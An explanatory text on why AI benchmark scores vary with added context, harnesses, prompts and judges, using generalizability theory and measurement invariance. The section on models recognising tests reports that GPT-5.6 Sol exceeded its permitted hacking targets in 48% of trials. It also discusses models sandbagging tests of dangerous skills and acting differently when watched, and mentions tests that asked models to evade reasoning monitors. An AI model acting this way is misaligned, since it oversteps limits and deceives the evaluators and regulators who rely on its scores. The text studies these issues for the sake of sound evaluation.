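Across the 32 model-benchmark pairs, Reynolds reports a median signed change in overall accuracy of .0068, ignoring direction, and a median absolute change of .0678. The second figure appears to use values not corrected for chance. The median of the corrected values is about .04, still roughly six times the change in overall accuracy. Reynolds also warns against treating the 32 results as independent, because many of them share questions and use related models.

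An evaluator has to run each model to find its fragile questions, and can't remove them from the benchmark once for all models. The changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, so a question lost by one model was no more likely than any other to be lost by another. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers into halves, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average, so noise alone doesn't explain the lack of correlation between models. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. Questions on which a model was already unsure tended to change somewhat more, though in either direction.

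Users are unlikely to send a model 21,000 characters of gibberish, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random web pages, random tokens, and earlier questions from the same benchmark with the model's answers. These texts are more realistic, but they could contain something useful by chance. All of them changed GPT-5.4's results on individual questions, and the earlier questions produced the largest mean absolute change. Different kinds of text affected only partly overlapping sets of questions. Ten tokens of gibberish were enough to change some results, but for GPT-5.4 these changes had almost no correlation (0.08) with those caused by 10,000 tokens. If a model's results stay the same when a short irrelevant text is added, that is therefore only weak evidence that they will stay the same with a long one.

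Reasoning greatly reduces the effect of surrounding text. When GPT-4.1 worked through MMLU-Pro questions step by step, its mean absolute change fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 also became much steadier with a low reasoning setting, but higher settings did not remove the remaining losses. Reasoning may help because writing out the steps lets a model catch slips in calculation, which made up 62% of the errors that the text introduced on MMLU-Pro without reasoning. With high reasoning, these slips largely disappeared, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

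Models with higher scores aren't always more stable. After its developer trained it to follow instructions, Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, scored 78.5% on MMLU, up from 58.5%, but its loss on the worst tenth rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

As with rewording, then, claims about average accuracy mostly survive the added text, but claims about particular questions do not, at least without reasoning.

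*StabilityBench* (2026) alters the interaction around a question and reports an "Effect Rate", the share of questions whose answer changed in either direction, separately from its measures of degradation. This rate is easy to understand, but it counts a changed answer the same whether the model had previously got the question right about half the time or every time.

### Context in a test of stereotypes

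The added text in those experiments was unrelated to the questions. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* tested text on the same subject that should not affect the answer.

The study used 360 sentence templates, each about two people. In one of them, a mechanic calls a customer to say that "BLANK had completed the repair", and the model has to fill the blank with "he" or "she". Nothing in the sentence reveals the mechanic's gender. The model saw each template alone and after each of four opening sentences. Two of these were about the same mechanic and customer and referred to the customer as either "he" or "she". The other two were unrelated and contained no pronouns. Half the runs listed the masculine pronoun first, and half listed the feminine first.

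The customer's gender is no evidence of the mechanic's, but in most of the five models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the pronoun chosen for the mechanic, ahead of common stereotypes about the role. When the models saw the templates alone, the choices of four of them correlated with those stereotypes. Adding the opening sentence weakened or eliminated most of these correlations. The unrelated sentences generally had a smaller effect.

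The study tested whether the customer's pronoun only shifts a model's fixed tendency to write "he" or "she" for a mechanic, perhaps because the model tends to repeat recent words. An evaluator could measure such a shift and correct for it. The study grouped the templates into 180 pairs, such as one sentence about the mechanic and one about the customer, and applied Contextuality-by-Default, a method that tests whether the answers depend on context in a way that shifts in the individual answers cannot explain. They did in 19% of the pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B, 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, 27% for GPT OSS 20B, 39% for Gemma 3 12B and 52% for Phi-4. For these pairs, measuring the model's tendency without context and applying a correction would not work.

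The percentages count a pair if the effect appeared with at least one order of the options. The order mattered a lot: for GPT OSS 20B, more than a quarter of the pairs showed the effect when the masculine pronoun came first, but only 3% did when the feminine pronoun came first. The study also didn't compare the models with people, who might be influenced by the customer's pronoun too.

In this test of bias, either pronoun is an acceptable answer, so a small change in context can determine which one the model chooses. A maths problem has one right answer, which the model may strongly favour. Context may therefore matter less in capability tests, but the study shows that an evaluator should not assume it shifts scores by a constant amount. If a model will answer maths questions in the middle of long tutoring sessions, the evaluator should test it in that setting.

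### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with human players, so finishing a game is not enough for full marks.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. It published both results in September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched the model.

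The harnesses differ in what they keep from one request to the next. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning and, when the conversation gets long, summarises the earlier part, which OpenAI calls compaction. For example, if the model works out on its twelfth move that a red tile opens a door, the Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning, whereas with the Standard harness the model may have to work it out again unless it made a note.

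ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

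The two headline figures, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, are each the best of six results. The first was obtained at maximum effort and the second at high effort, so comparing them changes both the harness and the effort level. At equal effort, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 81 points. Changing the effort level moves the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by about 3 with the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator who had tested effort in only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

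The model used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses, so more computation does not explain the higher scores.

### Other models and harnesses

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its attempts, the model started each move by interpreting the game afresh. The official harness discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

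OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, tested only one model, and published a score only for the two settings together. To separate their effects, it would need four runs on the same games: one with neither setting, one with each alone and one with both. The GPT-6 Astra result also lacks separate scores for each setting, so we know that better memory helped but not how much of the gain came from the kept reasoning and how much from the summaries.

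The effect extends beyond OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Clearing every level is not the same as scoring 100%, because the score also depends on the number of actions. Still, a reader who saw only the Standard results (30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra) might have wrongly concluded that many of the games were beyond Claude Opus 5.

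### A claim about a model or about a product

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A footnote says that the harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance" and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. In July, OpenAI had argued that people comparing models should use the settings its products use, because its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning.

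ARC Prize reports both figures and says they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

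The 62.7% is roughly the model's score and the 99.9% roughly the product's, but the Standard harness is also software, and the way it handles memory affects the score. No one can run the model on these games without some harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same conditions, but if a developer has trained its model to expect its earlier reasoning, those conditions may suit it less well than a rival's model. A gap between two models' scores could therefore partly reflect their training for different software.

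The right figure depends on the claim. To show that GPT-6 Astra is better at these games than GPT-5.6 Sol under equal conditions, an evaluator should compare their scores with the Standard harness, 62.7% and 7.8%. A developer who plans to build on GPT-6 Astra with reasoning kept and compaction turned on will learn more from the 99.9% score. To claim that GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Opus 5 when each has the best available software, an evaluator would have to run both with that software on the same games and score them by the same rule.

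OpenAI's results table puts GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, measured with the Provider Adapter, next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both measured with the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning the harness. On like-for-like figures, GPT-6 Astra still leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 55 points, instead of 92.

"The product" also needs to be described more exactly. OpenAI notes that it ran its tests in a research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently because its instructions and tools differ. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a new feature lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session instead of relying on repeated summaries (compaction). OpenAI planned to make this feature the default within weeks, after which a score measured with compaction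 would describe a set-up that many Codex users no longer had.

Comparisons with people raise the same issue. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, which is an argument for letting the model do the same. But the human players had no scratch pad, and the model can write notes in either harness. ARC Prize also tried a third harness in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and does not consider them comparable with the human tests.

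### When a model can tell that it is a test

Benchmark questions are often tidy, with one right answer and sometimes an instruction to put a number alone on the last line. A model that has read thousands of them in training may recognise a new one as a test. If it then behaves differently, its score is weaker evidence of how it performs in ordinary use. It might check its work more carefully, follow rules it would otherwise break, or deliberately do badly.

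Suppose a model recognises a share *p* of the test items as a test, and answers correctly with probability *a* when it does and *b* when it doesn't. Its score is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If it recognises 60% of the items and its accuracy is 90% on those and 80% on the rest, it scores 86%. Suppose also that real requests are otherwise just like the test items. If the model never mistakes them for tests, its accuracy in use will be 80%. If it mistakes a share *q* of them for tests, the score overstates its accuracy in use by (*p* − *q*)(*a* − *b*). This difference is zero when *a* and *b* are equal, even if the model recognises every test.

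An evaluator can't find *a* and *b* by sorting the items into recognised and unrecognised ones, because the recognised items may be easier. The same item has to appear in both settings. The problem about the shopkeeper's crates could become a message from a small shop's owner who sells 12 crates a day at 5 dollars each, opens seven days a week and wants to know what income to expect. This changes the wording as well as the setting, so a third version should use the same chatty message and add that it comes from a maths test. Any consistent difference between the second and third versions is more likely to come from the announcement, though the model may not treat the announcement as true, and it may treat both versions as tests.

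Measuring *p* is hard too. Asking the model whether a conversation was a test may suggest the answer. A model that says "yes" to 90% of tests is not good at recognising them if it also says "yes" to 85% of real conversations, so the evaluator needs to ask about both. Looking for unprompted remarks such as "this seems to be a test" in the model's written reasoning avoids the leading question but misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. If a newer model's reasoning contains fewer remarks about tests, the model may recognise fewer tests or may just write less about them.

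OpenAI notes that models are not told how they will be scored on ARC-AGI-3. A model that recognised the games from descriptions of the benchmark in its training data might use fewer actions to score better. A model that treated them as ordinary games would have less reason to do so and might explore more. The two models' scores could then differ even if they were equally good at working out the rules.

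Test detection is a limited problem for many capability claims, because detecting a test won't enable a model to solve a problem it otherwise couldn't. Detection can still increase its effort, though, and a model that detects a test of a dangerous skill might perform below its ability. A regulator who relied on that score would underestimate the risk.

Whether a model recognises a test matters most when the claim is about how the model will behave. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the released product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra may keep to its limits, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. To tell which, an evaluator would need to know how it behaves on similar tasks that it believes are real.

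## Working out how many prompts, items and judges are needed

An evaluator can average a score over many prompts, items and judges to reduce the effect of any one of them, but every added combination costs money. Generalizability theory is a way to estimate from a small trial how much adding more of each would help. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s for tests of people.

An AI evaluation measures a system, meaning a model together with its settings, whereas an educational test usually measures a person. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the prompt, the item or the judge.

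### Splitting the variation in a pilot

Suppose an evaluator wants to rank 20 models on maths word problems. In a pilot, every model answers the same 100 problems under each of the same five prompts, which gives 10,000 answers. Because this design is crossed (every model meets every combination of problem and prompt), the evaluator can separate several sources of variation:

- System: some models are right more often than others overall. This is what the evaluator wants to measure.
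- Prompt and item: some prompts help all the models, and some problems are hard for all of them.
- System-by-prompt: a prompt helps some models more than others.
- System-by-item: a problem is unusually hard or easy for a particular model.
- The remaining interaction: whatever is peculiar to one model on one problem under one prompt, including chance.

An example with two models shows how to calculate the interaction between model and prompt. Model A scores 86% under the first prompt and 80% under the second, while model B scores 80% and 82%. A averages 83% and B 81%, and the two models together average 83% under the first prompt and 81% under the second. With these averages, if changing the prompt affected both models equally, A would score 84% and 82%, and B would score 82% and 80%. Each actual score differs from these by 2 points, which is the size of the interaction. This is large enough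 that A leads under the first prompt and B leads under the second.

Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, does this for all the models, prompts and problems, and estimates a variance for each source. Suppose it gives .0040 for system, .0010 for system-by-prompt and .16 for system-by-item. For simplicity, we set the remaining interaction to zero. Taking square roots, we find that the models typically differ from their average by about 6 percentage points, and that a prompt typically shifts a model by about 3 points relative to the others. The figure for a single problem is so large, at 40 points, because each answer is either right or wrong.

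### Predicting the error of a larger test

The evaluator can now predict how well a larger test would rank the models. The generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛₚ/nₚ + σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛₚᵢ/(nₚnᵢ))

- σ²ₛ is the system variance.
- σ²ₛₚ, σ²ₛᵢ and σ²ₛₚᵢ are the system-by-prompt, system-by-item and remaining variances.
- nₚ and nᵢ are the numbers of prompts and items in the planned test.

Every term after σ²ₛ in the denominator is error variance. Each term shrinks as the test averages over more of the conditions that cause it. A coefficient of .74 means that if the evaluator repeated the test with new prompts and items, the models' two sets of scores would correlate at about .74. Researchers often aim for .80.

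| Prompts | Items | Error variance | Coefficient | Smallest significant gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | .0010 + .0004 = .0014 | .74 | 10.4 points |
| 1 | 4,000 | .0010 + .00004 = .00104 | .79 | 8.9 points |
| 1 | No limit | .0010 | .80 | 8.8 points |
| 5 | 400 | .0002 + .0004 = .0006 | .87 | 6.8 points |

The last column is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), the usual 5% threshold for a difference between two scores.

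With one prompt, the coefficient cannot exceed .0040/(.0040 + .0010) = .80, however many items the evaluator writes. Using ten times as many items raises it by only .05, while adding four prompts raises it by .13. The same holds for any facet. More items average out only the error that varies from item to item, so if the whole test uses one prompt or one judge, any advantage or disadvantage it gives particular models stays in the scores.

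The test with five prompts takes 2,000 answers from each model. The evaluator could get nearly the same benefit from 400 answers per model by using each prompt for a different 80 of the 400 problems, with the same assignment for every model. The coefficient would still be .87 if the remaining interaction were zero. In practice the interaction is never quite zero, and 400 answers average out less of it than 2,000 do, so the coefficient would be somewhat lower.

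The formula leaves out the prompt and item effects that all models share, because they cancel when every model takes the same test. But they matter if the evaluator wants to know whether a model clears a fixed pass mark, since an easy set of problems raises every score.

### A narrower claim has less error

The calculation above treats the prompt as a random facet because the evaluator wants the ranking to hold for other prompts like these. A company that will only ever use one prompt needs the ranking to hold only for that prompt. If a model does 3 points better under that prompt, the company wants those points in the score, so it would treat the prompt as fixed and move the system-by-prompt variance from the error to the part being measured. With one prompt and 400 items, the coefficient is then .0050/.0054, or .93.

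So the same answers rank the models with a reliability of .93 for this prompt and .74 for prompts in general. *Beyond classical metrics*, which discusses generalizability theory in psychophysiology, explains that reliability is always relative to a "universe of generalization", the range of conditions over which the researcher wants the result to hold.

### Where the error comes from in real evaluations

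Messing (2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*) ran pilots of this kind on several benchmarks, mostly to find the error in average scores rather than rankings. The largest source of error differed between benchmarks.

On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, language models judge whether an answer is unsafe. Messing took 141 answers from four models and had three judges rate each one eight times under each of five wordings of the judging prompt. About 73% of the variance in the average score involved the judges, who differed in overall strictness, in their verdicts on particular answers and in how they responded to the prompt. Going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% and require nine times as many judgments. The full design would require 120 times as many judgments as the version with one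 prompt and one judge, and would reduce the error by only a further 5%.

MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. In a pilot with 200 questions, four prompts and three models, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompts for less than 3%. An evaluator should therefore add questions first, and add prompts only when the questions run out. In simulations, this plan had about half the error of a one-prompt plan at large budgets, largely because there were no more questions to add to the one-prompt plan. Asking each question three times left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as Messing's plan for the same number of calls.

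Ignoring a facet can also make a large test more misleading than a small one. Messing had three language models judge 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, using five prompts. The average over all judges and prompts was treated as the right value. The ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the right value only 78% of the time. As matches accumulate, the interval narrows around the result from that judge and prompt, which may differ from the average.

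Harnesses are another facet, as the two GPT-6 Astra scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on command-line tasks, and its leaderboard intervals reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing used results from 17 models and six harnesses to add the error from tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

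### The same ceiling for judges

Messing's model has no term for judges that favour particular systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) examines that term in benchmarks where a language model marks open-ended answers. If one judge does all the marking, the coefficient cannot exceed σ²ₛ/(σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ), where σ²ₛⱼ is the system-by-judge variance. The limit for a single prompt has the same form, with system-by-prompt variance in place of σ²ₛⱼ.

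Anand measured the ceiling with 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges each scored the systems' answers three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from three public benchmarks and a set that Anand built by keeping the items on which systems differed most. Anand included three of the judges only to test how much the choice of judge matters: a deliberately weak model, an old model, and a second copy of a judge accessed through another provider. Anand therefore prefers the results from the other six.

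| Source of the items | Ceiling with one judge, from all nine | Ceiling with one judge, from the six current models | Judges needed for .80 with 30 items (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | .600 | .798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .706 | .829 | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's own set | .746 | .929 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | .792 | .918 | 2 / 1 |

One current judge can be enough for three of the four sets. The estimate for MT-Bench falls just short of .80, but its 95% interval runs from .68 to .87, so the true value could be on either side. The formula implies that there is a ceiling, but its height depends on which judges the evaluator would accept.

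The ceiling and the number of judges needed also depend on what the judges have to do. On the same questions, systems and judges, switching from Anand's general scoring guide to MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from .623 to .798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When the judges instead had to say which of two answers was better, the ceiling rose to .986, though only 11 systems contributed to that figure. In these comparisons, an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, so an evaluator who uses this method should run every comparison in both orders.

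The result also depends on what Anand counts as a system. Two of the 42 systems may be the same model with different prompts, so part of the variance between systems comes from the prompts. When Anand treated the model, rather than the system, as the thing being measured, MT-Bench's ceiling with nine judges fell from .600 to .404.

Some published gains look too small for a single judge to detect. Anand found 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on a 0–5 scale. With one judge and MT-Bench's full 80 questions, the smallest significant gap was 0.54 points. MT-Bench's own scoring instructions would lower this threshold only slightly.

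Judges also differ in overall strictness. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench scores, in its default set-up, to these differences. A harsh judge that takes half a point off every model's score doesn't change the ranking, but it may put a model below a pass mark.

### One score for safety

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a scaffold, which is software that breaks up or checks the model's work. Gringras ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on four safety benchmarks. These test for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed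 60,112 responses.

| Set-up | What it does | Safe answers, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Sends the question to the model | 75.9% |
| ReAct | Lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | Has a second copy of the model criticise the answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question into parts and combines the answers | 68.6% |

Map-reduce usually removed the answer options from the parts it sent out, so the model often worked on an open question before choosing an option. That may explain some of the drop. In a separate experiment with 220 questions, removing the options raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 19.6 points and lowered accuracy on MMLU by 9.2 points. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open ones, so the difference in marking may explain part of these gaps.

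The average also hides large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Claude Opus 4.6 had written most of the testing software, which could have favoured it, but map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Gringras left that model out.

Gringras then asked whether a single safety score, averaged over the benchmarks and scaffolds, would rank the models dependably. Gringras treated both facets as random because the ranking was supposed to hold for other safety benchmarks and other scaffolds. One model had no usable sycophancy results, so the analysis covered the other five. The coefficient was .25, with a 95% interval from 0 to .88, so the averaged score could be anywhere from nearly useless to quite good for ranking models.

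The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the variance in this analysis. A model that did well on bias might do badly on sycophancy, so its rank depended heavily on which benchmarks Gringras chose. Scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in a separate analysis of individual answers. But that figure covers only their average effect, in which opposite effects, such as those on Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, largely cancel.

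With 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, Gringras projects a coefficient of .51. If the error fell in proportion to the number of benchmarks, reaching .80 would take nearly 50, though the interval makes this figure very rough. The estimate also changes with the data and method. It is .58 without the sycophancy benchmark, .37 with a method that can include the sixth model, and 0 on the data before Gringras removed faulty records.

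Adding benchmarks may also be the wrong remedy. If one model is less biased but more sycophantic than another, the interaction between model and benchmark reflects a real difference between them, and averaging across benchmarks hides it. Gringras recommends reporting each model's result on each benchmark in each set-up. A buyer who cares about bias can then use the bias score and ignore the rest.

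### What a pilot can miss

A pilot with few systems gives a poor estimate of the system variance (how much systems differ), and the coefficient depends on that estimate. Five models is very few, and even with 42 systems, Anand's interval for the system variance was wider than the estimate. The error variance is much easier to estimate because the estimate uses thousands of answers. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest detectable gap, which does not depend on the system variance.

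The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. If our evaluator replaced the 20 models with 20 closely matched ones, the system variance might fall from .0040 to .0010. With one prompt and 400 items, the coefficient would then be .42 instead of .74, although the test would be just as precise. Models are closely matched near the top of leaderboards, where most readers want to compare them. Anand estimates that a single judge would do little better than chance at ordering two neighbouring systems from the top ten, getting the order wrong 45% to 49% of the time.

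A pilot cannot estimate the effect of facets it held constant. If all 20 models run in one harness that suits some of them, their advantage counts as system variance and makes the coefficient too high. Likewise, a pilot with five English prompts cannot show how the ranking would change in Spanish.

Even for a facet that the pilot varies, the formula assumes that the conditions are a random sample from the range the claim covers. *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum*, which applies the theory to tutors' ratings, says that the sampled conditions should be exchangeable with any other sample. Prompts that one person wrote in an afternoon are unlikely to meet this standard. They may resemble each other more than users' prompts do, so the estimate of system-by-prompt variance may be too low. As Jo and Wilson showed for rewordings, averaging over more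 prompts from the same source does not remove the bias they share.

One unsuitable prompt can inflate the prompts' share of the variance. Messing wrote a fifth prompt for MMLU that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies ran past the length limit. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompts' share from under 3% to 70%. Messing excluded the prompt because all the prompts in a pilot have to set the same task and ask for the same answer format. Deciding which prompts qualify is a judgement about the construct, and the evaluator has to make it before calculating anything.

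### Dependable rankings of the wrong thing

A coefficient of .95 would not show whether the test had ranked the 20 models by mathematical reasoning or by how many of the problems they had memorised, and neither would perfect agreement between repeated runs.

Anand tested whether a higher coefficient brings a ranking closer to expert opinion, using SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people have rated. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the coefficient from .71 to .96. But the ranking's correlation with that of three human experts rose only from .60 to .71, and stopped improving well before the largest design. The judges picked out the experts' top three systems 23% to 32% of the time, compared with about 19% by chance.

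An evaluator can even raise the coefficient by changing what the test measures. Anand's items had the highest ceiling with current judges because Anand had chosen them for how well they separated systems. Anand says that they do not represent any set of tasks. An evaluator who selected from the 400 word problems in the same way might keep mostly trick questions, and the resulting ranking would be more dependable but less informative about ordinary word problems.

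Judges who agree with each other may share a mistake. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school maths lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with those of trained human observers. Hardy and Kim also compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned, and split the error by model, prompt, lesson and aspect of teaching. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so averaging over more models and prompts would leave most of it. Combining the models, by requiring a unanimous verdict or by giving more weight to those that did better on teaching benchmarks, made the ratings match the pupils' learning even less well.

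## Checking that a test works alike for different models, languages and humans

A benchmark can rank models the same way every time and still be unfair to some of them, such as those that lose marks for answering in full sentences. Psychologists face the same problem when people from different countries or schools take one test, and they have developed ways to detect it.

### Meredith's definition

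The property they check for is measurement invariance, which William Meredith set out formally in a 1993 paper. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, writes the full condition as

P(X | ξ, G) = P(X | ξ)

- X is the test-taker's score or set of scores.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability, which nobody can observe directly.
- G is the group, such as a family of models.
- P(X | ξ) is the probability of each possible score, given the ability.

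Under this definition, once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing its group doesn't help us predict its score any better. One family of models can still be more able than another.

### Four levels of invariance

To test this, researchers need a model of how ability produces scores. Suppose we divide the 400 word problems into four sets of 100, about money, distances, ages and mixtures. The usual model for a test-taker's score on one set is

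x = τ + λξ + δ

- τ, the intercept, is the score we expect when ability is zero. Researchers usually set zero at the average ability of one of the groups.
- λ, the loading, is the number of points the score rises for each unit of ability.
- δ, the residual, is everything else that affects the score, including chance.

Researchers then ask how much of this model is the same in every group. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

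| Level | What has to be the same | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which sets depend on which ability | The general structure of the test in each group |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly ability is related to something else, such as model size, in each group |
| Scalar | The intercepts | The groups' average scores |
| Strict | The spread of the residuals | Individual test-takers from different groups, according to Meredith |

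### Why intercepts matter

Suppose model families A and B both have an average ability of zero, and each unit of ability adds 10 points on every set. On problems about money, models in family B tend to write answers like "240 dollars", which the scoring program marks wrong.

| Set | Average score, family A | Average score, family B |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 80% | 60% |
| Distances | 80% | 80% |
| Ages | 80% | 80% |
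| Mixtures | 80% | 80% |
| All four | 80% | 75% |

The 5-point gap comes entirely from the intercept for money problems. We would see the same overall gap if the intercepts were equal and family B's average ability were half a unit lower. So we can't tell from the overall scores whether family A is better at maths.

The scores on the four sets help distinguish lower ability from strict scoring, because with lower ability family B would lose 5 points on each set instead of 20 points on one. But if the program's strictness had lowered family B's score by 5 points on every set, the results would look the same as lower ability. Statistical checks can find unfairness that affects some items more than others, but an evaluator needs other evidence, such as a second scoring method, to rule out unfairness that affects all items equally.

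### Item response theory

A single problem is either right or wrong, so a straight-line model suits it badly. Item response theory uses a curve instead:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of a right answer is 50%. If *a* is 1, the chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit (called a logit) above difficulty, and to 88% at two units. A simpler version of the theory uses the same discrimination for every item. A more complex one adds a guessing parameter, which sets a minimum chance of a right answer, such as 25% on a question with four options.

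Invariance here means that an item has the same curve in every group. An item whose curve differs between groups shows differential item functioning, or DIF. Suppose the shopkeeper problem has a difficulty of 0 for family A and 1 for family B, with a discrimination of 1 in both. A family A model with an ability of 0.5 then has a 62% chance of solving the problem, while a family B model with the same ability has a 38% chance.

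### The Mantel-Haenszel check

Evaluators can look for differential item functioning (DIF) without fitting any curves by using the Mantel-Haenszel method. It compares test-takers from two groups who have similar total scores to see whether one group still does worse on a particular item. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised the method in 1959 for medical studies, and testing researchers took it up in the 1980s.

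Suppose 50 models from each family take our benchmark, and we want to check the shopkeeper problem. We sort the models into two bands by total score (a real study would use more) and count right and wrong answers in each band.

| Band | Family | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower total scores | A | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Lower total scores | B | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Higher total scores | A | 9 | 1 | 90% |
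| Higher total scores | B | 32 | 8 | 80% |

Within each band, a larger share of family A's models than family B's solve the problem. The problem seems to favour B overall, with 70% of B's models solving it and only 58% of A's, because most of B's models are in the higher band.

The next step is to calculate an odds ratio for each band, by multiplying A's right answers by B's wrong ones and dividing by the product of the other two numbers. This gives (20 × 7)/(20 × 3) = 2.33 in the lower band and (9 × 8)/(1 × 32) = 2.25 in the higher one. To combine the bands, we divide each product by the number of models in its band, which is 50 in both, and add up:

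(140/50 + 72/50) / (60/50 + 32/50) = 4.24/1.84 ≈ 2.3

At similar total scores, the odds that a model from family A solves the problem are about 2.3 times those for a model from family B. A ratio of 1 would mean no differential item functioning (DIF).

Finally, we ask whether chance could explain the result. Educational Testing Service sorts items into A (negligible DIF), B (moderate) and C (large). A ratio above about 1.9 is big enough for C, but the difference must also be statistically significant. With only 100 models, a difference at least this big would arise by chance about 29% of the time, so the shopkeeper problem gets an A. If we had four times as many models with the same proportions of right answers, the probability would be about 1%, and we would flag the problem.

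The total score used for matching may itself be unfair, so researchers often repeat the check after removing the flagged items from the total. This works only if most items are fair.

A flag also doesn't show what caused the difference. Family B may do worse on the shopkeeper problem because of how it writes its answers or because its models often fail to use the fact that a week has seven days. The claim determines whether either weakness should count, as it did for the other conditions of the test.

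### An audit of MMLU

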